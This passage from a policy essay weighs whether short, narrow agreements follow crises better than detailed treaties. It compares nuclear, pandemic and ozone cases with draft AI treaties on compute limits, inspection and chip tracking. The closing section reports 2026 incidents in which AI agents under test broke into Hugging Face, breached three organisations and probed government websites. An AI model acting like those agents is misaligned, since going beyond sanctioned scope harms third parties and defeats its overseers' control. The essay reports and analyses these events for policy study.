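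A ninth round ended on 13 November 2026 without an annex, though the negotiators said they had made significant progress. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reported plans for three more sessions between January and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the assembly of May 2027 as the new target. No government had yet been able to sign the agreement, nearly seven years after the emergency began.

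The Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes, one of the chairs of the talks, attributed the delay in May to the annex's "technical and legal complexity", which gives the simplicity claim some support. But a chair who needs both sides to keep talking has good reason to call a dispute technical. Governments disagree about who gets vaccines and who can enforce the promise, and they would still disagree if the text were only a page long.

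Postponing the annex resembles the delegation in Dodd–Frank, but it has worked much worse. Congress left its hard questions to agencies that could answer most of them without another vote, while the law was already in force. The health assembly gave its hard question to a working group open to all the same governments, where the same disagreement recurred. Governments could have let countries sign the rest of the agreement first, but developing countries would then have accepted surveillance duties before knowing what they would get in return. That is presumably why signing has to wait for the annex. For now, the assembly has only urged governments to follow the agreement voluntarily if another pandemic starts before it takes effect.

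The Chatham House paper treats COVID-19 as a warning and attributes the poor international response to disputes over the virus's origin, distrust of experts, national competition for vaccines and the weakness of the WHO. These problems probably slowed the treaty too, though the disagreement over sharing pathogens is older than the pandemic. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 because it expected that it could not afford the vaccines made from them, and the 2011 influenza arrangement took four years to negotiate.

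### Brevity, inspection and scope

| Agreement | From shock to signature | Earlier text | Scope | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Never signed | Acheson–Lilienthal report, written after Hiroshima | All dangerous atomic activity | International ownership and inspection, with penalties free from veto |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 5 articles | 9 months | Western draft of August 1962 | Nuclear tests, except underground | Each country's own instruments |
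| Chernobyl conventions, 17 and 19 articles | 5 months | IAEA guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | Reporting accidents that may affect other countries, and handling requests for help | None |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety, 35 articles | 8 years and 5 months | IAEA safety principles | Civilian power stations on land | National reports, reviewed by other governments |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement, 35 articles | Not open for signature after almost 7 years | International Health Regulations | Preventing and responding to pandemics, including sharing vaccines | National reports |

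The evidence supports the simplicity claim better here than it did in Congress. The agreements that states signed within a year of a shock have the shortest texts, and the most ambitious scheme failed. But short proposals failed too. Gromyko's ban of 1946 and the Soviet offer of 1961 were simple, and the Americans rejected both because they could not check compliance. Khrushchev turned down the Western draft for a partial test ban in August 1962 and later accepted it, though it was no shorter by then.

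The wish to avoid inspections explains the test ban's limited scope better than the wish for a short treaty does. A ban on all tests is easier to state than a ban on tests in three places, and would have needed a longer treaty only because of the clauses on inspectors. The two governments deadlocked over how many inspection visits to allow.

The effects of a treaty's length and its inspection rules are easier to separate in agreements that did not follow a shock. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which has only 14 articles and lets the original parties inspect one another's bases at any time, but neither had much to hide there. In 1987 they signed a treaty eliminating their medium-range missiles, with long protocols on how to destroy the missiles and inspect the sites. By then the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was willing to admit inspectors,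 and the treaty's length did not prevent agreement.

But inspection cannot be the whole explanation. The Pandemic Agreement provides for no inspectors, yet it is stalled over vaccines. In 1986, governments with nuclear industries objected to common safety standards, whether or not the standards came with inspectors. The test ban and the Chernobyl conventions succeeded because negotiators left out anything that a government whose support they needed would not accept. These omissions also shortened the texts, which makes brevity look more important than it was.

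Cutting scope works only if the remaining agreement is worth having. Fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests harmed everyone, so each side gained from stopping them even while underground tests continued. Early warning of a nuclear accident is useful even without rules on reactor design. But a developing country gains much less from an agreement to share virus samples if it leaves out vaccines.

Advance drafting helped with agreements between rivals, as it had with domestic packages. Both quick agreements started from texts that governments already knew, whereas the scheme behind the Baruch Plan was new, and work on it began after Hiroshima. But a familiar draft would hardly have changed Stalin's mind.

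The pattern could partly reflect how the cases were selected, since there are so few and all are well known. It supports a narrower version of the simplicity claim, that rivals are more likely to agree after a shock if the agreement covers less. Agreement on the parts they leave out may take a long time. Governments took 33 years after the partial test ban to agree on a treaty against all tests, and eight years after the Chernobyl conventions to agree on one on reactor safety.

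## What the record implies for detailed AI treaty drafts

Researchers have drafted several detailed treaties on artificial intelligence before any shock has made governments want one. Most of the drafts would regulate models by how much computation developers use to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and the specialised chips that supply it are easier to track because they are expensive and come from few manufacturers.

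### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed treaty text. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. Members of Congress and others had asked for concrete proposals, and MIRI responded with a preliminary version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the full report, which is more than fifty pages long, as an example of an agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished it under the same title in conference proceedings that July, and still conceded that the political will for it did not exist.

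The draft has fifteen articles. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement and appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Other states could join the agreement, and some might later join the council.

The fourth article bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no permission. Developers also may not use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the main limit. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. Under the draft, people could keep using those models but could not substantially improve them.

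To enforce the limit, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a declared site and monitored continuously. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips. Under the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A hobbyist with a few chips could therefore train small models freely but would find it very hard to break the ban.

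Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. That looks optimistic, since the estimate in an appendix for the smallest clusters runs into the second year. Other articles put chip factories under supervision, restrict research that would make training cheaper, protect whistleblowers, and allow a member to sabotage or bomb another country's AI facilities as a last resort. A country that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters first.

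Scher and colleagues call many of their numbers guesses, and in at least seven places they leave details to annexes. The annexes would have to define an AI chip, list the equipment used to make one, and explain how inspectors would monitor factories and training runs. These technical details would decide which companies the treaty affects.

### A treaty without a fixed number

The second draft leaves much more undecided. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and lists the provisions of a "conditional AI safety treaty". The treaty would let developers train models above a computation threshold unless auditors found the risk unacceptable. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, would set the threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it.

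The institutes would examine a model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors could check a company's security and management. Firms that rent out computing power would have to identify their customers and report how much each one used. The treaty would cover military as well as civilian models. Both the United States and China would have to join for it to work.

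| Decision | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the threshold | 10^24 FLOP, which the technical body can change, subject to an American or Chinese veto | AI safety institutes set and revise it |
| Whether a large run may go ahead | American and Chinese inspectors approve each run above 10^22 FLOP | Institutes audit the model during development |
| Which training methods are legal | The technical body keeps a list for monitored runs | No restriction |
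| Which research to restrict | A division of the technical body decides | No restriction |
| What happens after a breach | The Executive Council can call for sanctions, and members may act alone as a last resort | Each state enforces the treaty, including any pause |

Leaving out the compute threshold avoids an argument that specialists have not settled. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed one of the strictest limits, 10^21 FLOP, with a review conference at least once a year. The campaign group PauseAI proposed 10^25, ten thousand times as high. But leaving out the threshold also leaves open who has to change their behaviour. A threshold of 10^21 FLOP would affect many companies and universities, while one of 10^26 might affect only a handful of companies.

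Legislators often delegate such choices, as Congress did in the Dodd–Frank Act, but the agencies in that case answered to one government. Scholefield and colleagues include no rule for settling disagreements between institutes in different countries, such as an American one and a Chinese one.

### Chatham House and the Kigali Amendment

The Chatham House paper on AI crises recommends preparing agreements that governments could adopt quickly after a disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues want states to settle the main obligations, the wording and the general approach to enforcement in advance. Each agreement should be modular, so governments could pick the parts that fit the crisis, and should rely on existing bodies where possible. States could leave the hardest questions, such as who pays and how much sovereignty to give up, until they decide to bring an agreement into force.

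They also suggest agreeing on "red lines" beforehand. Crossing one, for example by using AI to design a biological weapon, would activate a procedure for reporting the threat. Some procedures would not need a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI.

The proposal is partly circular. The paper argues that the American and Chinese governments will not make binding commitments now, and that a crisis may change their minds. Yet its first requirement is that states agree on the main obligations before the crisis. Leaving the contentious parts until later makes an early agreement easier, but it can postpone the central bargain, as happened when the WHO Pandemic Agreement left that bargain to an annex.

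Wilkinson and colleagues cite the 2016 Kigali Amendment as an example of an agreement that was ready in advance. It limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer. They write that an American-led draft existed years before the politics were favourable, and that countries could also try out positions in informal talks.

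No sudden shock seems to have played a part in the deal to limit HFCs. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed limits in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico soon proposed their own text. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed in 2013 to work together on the gases, and India, long an opponent, made a proposal in 2015. Meanwhile, industry was developing substitutes. Under the final deal, rich countries began cutting their use in 2019, China and most developing countries had to freeze theirs in 2024, and India and several other hot countries have until 2028 to do so.

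The paper also describes the amendment as protecting the ozone layer, but the amendment's main purpose was to slow global warming, since HFCs do very little damage to ozone. Kigali is therefore a good example of advance drafting in ordinary politics, within a treaty that almost every country had already joined, but it is not evidence about crises. The IAEA guidelines behind the Chernobyl conventions would have been a better example.

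### Who wrote the drafts and who would run them

No government has endorsed either AI draft. Officials wrote the Bretton Woods plans, and agencies with objections raised them in private before the text became public. Nobody has put the MIRI draft through a comparable process. The American and Chinese defence ministries would presumably have strong views on inspectors in their data centres, and the draft accounts for this by allowing lighter checks at sensitive sites.

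An outside draft can still be useful. The War Department's bill on atomic energy failed, but it helped the Senate committee that worked on its replacement. Scher and colleagues may help officials in a similar way, whether or not the officials share their view of the danger. That would be a smaller role than Harry Dexter White's plan had, and negotiators would still have to win over their own governments.

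No existing body is ready to take on the powers in the MIRI draft. The draft's Coalition Technical Body would need separate divisions for chips, research controls, intelligence and other matters, as well as inspectors whom both the United States and China accept. For comparison, governments approved the IAEA's statute in 1956, eleven years after Hiroshima.

Scholefield and colleagues avoid this delay by relying on existing institutes, but these may not be able to do the job. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The review discusses Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous skills is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. The treaty would still require officials to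 use such tests to decide whether to stop a project worth billions of dollars.

China's position is also uncertain. When the review appeared in 2025, China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. National institutes may get full access only to models made in their own country. If so, the American government would have to trust a Chinese body's verdict on a Chinese model, and vice versa. Britain and the United States have tested models together, but they are allies.

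The institutes are also small. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the British government committed £100 million to its institute over two years, less than the largest AI companies spend in a week. A treaty could provide more money, but training staff and earning the trust of other governments would take longer.

### How far American and Chinese experts agree

Specialists in the two countries agree to some extent. Scientists from both have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where they have discussed limits that no developer should cross. Experts from more than thirty countries contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government commissioned to survey the evidence. In September 2025 more than 300 scientists, policymakers and other experts called for global red lines on AI.

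Experts' agreement about AI risk seems broad but shallow. They can agree that AI might help someone make a biological weapon and still disagree about whether to ban large training runs. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. That share is striking, but most respondents put the chance lower, and the 38 per cent do not necessarily favour a ban that could last for decades.

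People who attend international AI safety meetings probably worry about AI safety more than their colleagues do. In the 1940s, American officials likewise chose monetary experts who shared their general outlook. But those experts worked for their treasuries and could make informal commitments on their behalf. Few of the AI scientists have that authority, so a joint statement by an American and a Chinese professor is weak evidence of what either government would sign.

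### Verification between rivals

The negotiators of the 1963 test ban avoided a dispute over inspectors by leaving out underground tests. Wilkinson and colleagues identify a similar dispute over AI. They say China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to the training process or to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. American governments, by contrast, see no reason to restrict their industry by treaty when they could regulate it at home.

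The MIRI draft would require access that China is said to refuse. Before a monitored run starts, the developer would have to submit all its training code and data, and inspectors could ask for copies of the model during and after training. Under another article, governments would not gain access to models they did not train, but the technical body would have to pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Negotiators would have to specify whether that information includes copies of a rival's model.

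Satellites can do some of the monitoring without inspectors. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s because of their size, heat and power use. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be hard to find. Yet a cluster of 1,000 could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than twelve days.

If negotiators gave up on inspectors and relied on satellites alone, they would have to set the limit near 10^26 FLOP to be sure of catching a breach within a hundred days. In that time, a hidden data centre with almost 10,000 chips, just too small to be noticed, could perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 86 times the draft's limit. Even with the higher limit, a satellite image cannot show whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one for customers. A treaty that relied on satellites would probably have to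 limit the number or size of data centres instead of the training inside them.

The existing stock of chips is another problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 H100s running together could perform 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. If China declared only some of its smuggled chips, the United States could not easily tell how many it had left out.

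The draft is weak on undeclared sites. If the United States suspected a secret data centre in China, it could request a challenge inspection, but both members of the Executive Council would have to agree, and China is one of them. China could also reject individual inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft used as a model, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote to stop it. The veto makes the AI agreement easier to sign, since Baruch's attempt to abolish the veto over punishment antagonised even friendly governments. But a country that cannot get an inspection could be left with little more than its own spies, sanctions and the article that permits attacks.

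Scher and colleagues hope that chips will eventually report their own use. They adopt an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop devices that could resist tampering by a capable government. Until then, they see no good alternative to continuous inspection or switching the chips off. Verification might therefore be one of the few parts of the treaty that technical work could make easier before a crisis.

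### Why the parts are hard to separate

Wilkinson and colleagues want modules that governments can choose from, while the articles of the MIRI draft depend on one another. For example, a limit on computation would weaken steadily without limits on research, and eventually even ordinary computers might matter. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. On that trend, 10^24 FLOP would achieve after three years what took 2.7 × 10^25 at the start. The transformer architecture behind current language models alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

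A limit on training would be worth something without research controls, but its value would decline every year. This makes it harder to reach agreement by cutting scope, as the negotiators of the 1963 test ban did. Research controls are among the provisions that scientists and companies would most dislike. They would also be hard to check, because a few people with ordinary equipment might be able to work in secret.

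In return, the draft would let members buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval, while countries outside would normally be refused. That might attract a country that needs chips and has few. It gives much less to the United States, which the authors admit would have to surrender its technological lead. Leaders in Congress could win votes for emergency laws with money and tax breaks, but nothing in the draft would obviously compensate the companies with the largest clusters.

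Smaller agreements would be easier to separate from the full package. Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical path that starts with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. The two countries would then set up secure communications, confidentially report their most important AI systems to each other, and announce very large training runs in advance. Limits would come later. Each early step would have some value on its own, as the Chernobyl conventions did, and none would require inspectors.

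Another option is a framework convention, a treaty that states general duties and leaves the specific ones to later protocols. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, recommend this for AI. They advise governments to list the protocols and set a timetable at the start, and to decide early how to verify compliance. This would reduce the risk that the treaty never becomes specific. The pandemic talks show that governments may still miss the timetable if they disagree about the central exchange.

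### A threshold that a technical body may lower

The rule for changing the training limit shows how a technical decision can become a political one. In the MIRI draft, the Director-General of the technical body can change the limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless both the United States and China agree to continue it.

Suppose a new method lets developers train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, so the Director-General lowers the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. A Chinese company was preparing a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which inspectors could have approved the day before, and an American company finished a similar run last month. The Chinese government would fear that the order was protecting an American lead. The American government would have the same suspicion if the Chinese company had finished first.

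American officials would worry that China could refuse to extend the order after thirty days, which would bring back the old limit. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could then complete the Chinese run in about 14 hours, leaving almost no time to respond.

As a second check, the American inspector could still refuse permission, because any run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both countries. Under the draft, inspectors must check that the developer uses only approved methods, and the technical body may deny a run if its staff cannot see enough of the data. But the draft does not limit refusals to these cases, and either country's inspector may withhold approval or demand changes. Each government would therefore have reason to fear that its rival would block useful models for commercial advantage, and might retaliate by blocking the rival's models.

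Scher and colleagues regard the need for consensus as a strength, because neither country could relax the rules alone. But the need for consensus also prevents either country from tightening them alone for more than thirty days. If training methods kept improving threefold each year, the limit would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two to remain as strict in practice, and both governments would have to consent each time. The research controls are meant to prevent such improvements, but Scher and colleagues expect that some progress may be impossible to stop.

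If members of the Montreal Protocol cannot reach consensus, they can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The change needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developed and most of the developing countries that vote, and it binds every member without new ratifications. No single country has a veto. It is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting such a rule for AI, which both consider vital to their security.

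The rule on exchange rates in the original IMF agreement suggests a compromise. Members could make small changes freely, while larger ones faced increasing scrutiny. An AI treaty might similarly let the technical body lower the limit by up to a factor of three in any year, and require American and Chinese consent beyond that. Governments would know in advance the most they could lose in a year. They would still have to agree on the factor, but only once, before anyone knew which company a particular cut would hurt.

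### Objections to drafting now

The most common objection to detailed treaty drafts is that governments lack the will to agree to a treaty, not a text to sign. Scher and colleagues accept that the will is missing, and Scholefield and colleagues think people may respond only to actual harm. Some researchers in their review conclude that treaties are out of reach for now and would rather strengthen existing organisations, technical standards and voluntary codes. The failure of the Baruch Plan supports the objection.

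Supporters of drafting reply that political will can appear suddenly, and that leaders will then need a text to negotiate from. Experts quickly turned the IAEA guidelines into treaties, which supports this reply. But the example also shows that it matters a great deal who produced the text. Governments had already seen the guidelines and had a role in the agency that issued them, while most have had no part in the AI drafts.

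Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, doubts the value of preventive treaties, which restrict a technology before it has done the harm they are meant to stop. The agreements that followed a shock give his doubts some support. Bretton Woods and the Chernobyl conventions responded to harm that had already happened. The Baruch Plan was closer to a preventive treaty, because it tried to stop an arms race that had barely begun, and it failed. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty kept weapons out of a continent that had none, but it required no one to give up much, whereas an agreement to stop training larger models would require large sacrifices immediately.

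According to Wilkinson and colleagues, Leicht argues that a coalition based on exchanging capabilities, such as chips and supply chains, may eventually prove stronger than one based on shared values. If so, states might accept common rules to get access to technology. This could bring in US allies, but it would do less to bring in China, which is building its own supply chain.

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, would build state capacity first. The case for this order is fairly strong, because a government that cannot test a model or count the chips on its territory could not carry out either draft, however well written. This capacity would also be useful if the next crisis were a bank failure or a cyberattack that no treaty had anticipated. But building it takes years, and a crisis may come sooner.

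The two approaches overlap. Scher and colleagues list steps governments could take immediately, such as locating data centres, hiring monitoring specialists, and setting up a hotline between American and Chinese officials. Most of these would appeal to someone who wanted no treaty. The two sides disagree mainly about whether to spend scarce time drafting clauses as well. Drafting takes comparatively little effort, and a detailed text makes flaws such as the inspection veto and the thirty-day rule easier to find. But numbers chosen for the models of 2025 will soon be out of date, so working out how to change a threshold is probably a better use of time than defending the figure of 10^24.

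### What governments adopted after the incidents of 2026

The summer of 2026 was a first, limited test. In July, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. METR, a group that tests AI systems, found in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, a pause the Associated Press linked to agents that had probed American government websites.

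Within days of that pause, on 25 September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reported that China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

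On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

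The incidents probably influenced the timing of the accord. Trump was still rejecting guardrails on AI in mid-September, and two weeks later he signed a document about them. But there were other pressures too. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised to match his commitment on evaluators. The accord's requests to several companies were therefore close to what they had already offered.

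In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on testing and security without an accident to prompt them. This suggests that an agreement of this kind did not require the 2026 incidents, though they may have been necessary to get one from Trump.

The link is weaker for the dialogue with China. The two leaders had trade and military matters to discuss anyway, and their governments had held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed later that year that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The incident channel looks like a more direct response to the summer's events, although negotiators could have borrowed the idea from the hotline of 1963. The channel also resembles the secure communications that Scher and colleagues propose, but nothing indicates that officials used their draft.

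Some other official action clearly did not begin with the attack on Hugging Face. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). In Europe, a law postponing some duties under the AI Act took effect on 27 July, eleven days after Hugging Face reported the break-in. In early September, the British government's update on AI listed no bill on the most advanced models.

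The incidents also lacked most of the features Wilkinson and colleagues associate with lasting international rules. They did not hurt the major powers equally. American companies caused them, so China could treat them as an American failure, and no international body had clear responsibility for them. A worse incident might meet these conditions and still produce only a hotline and a declaration. The simplicity claim fits the first weeks after the September announcements reasonably well, because what governments adopted was brief and general. But no government had proposed either of the detailed drafts, so we can't tell from the events of autumn 2026 whether a complex treaty would have failed.
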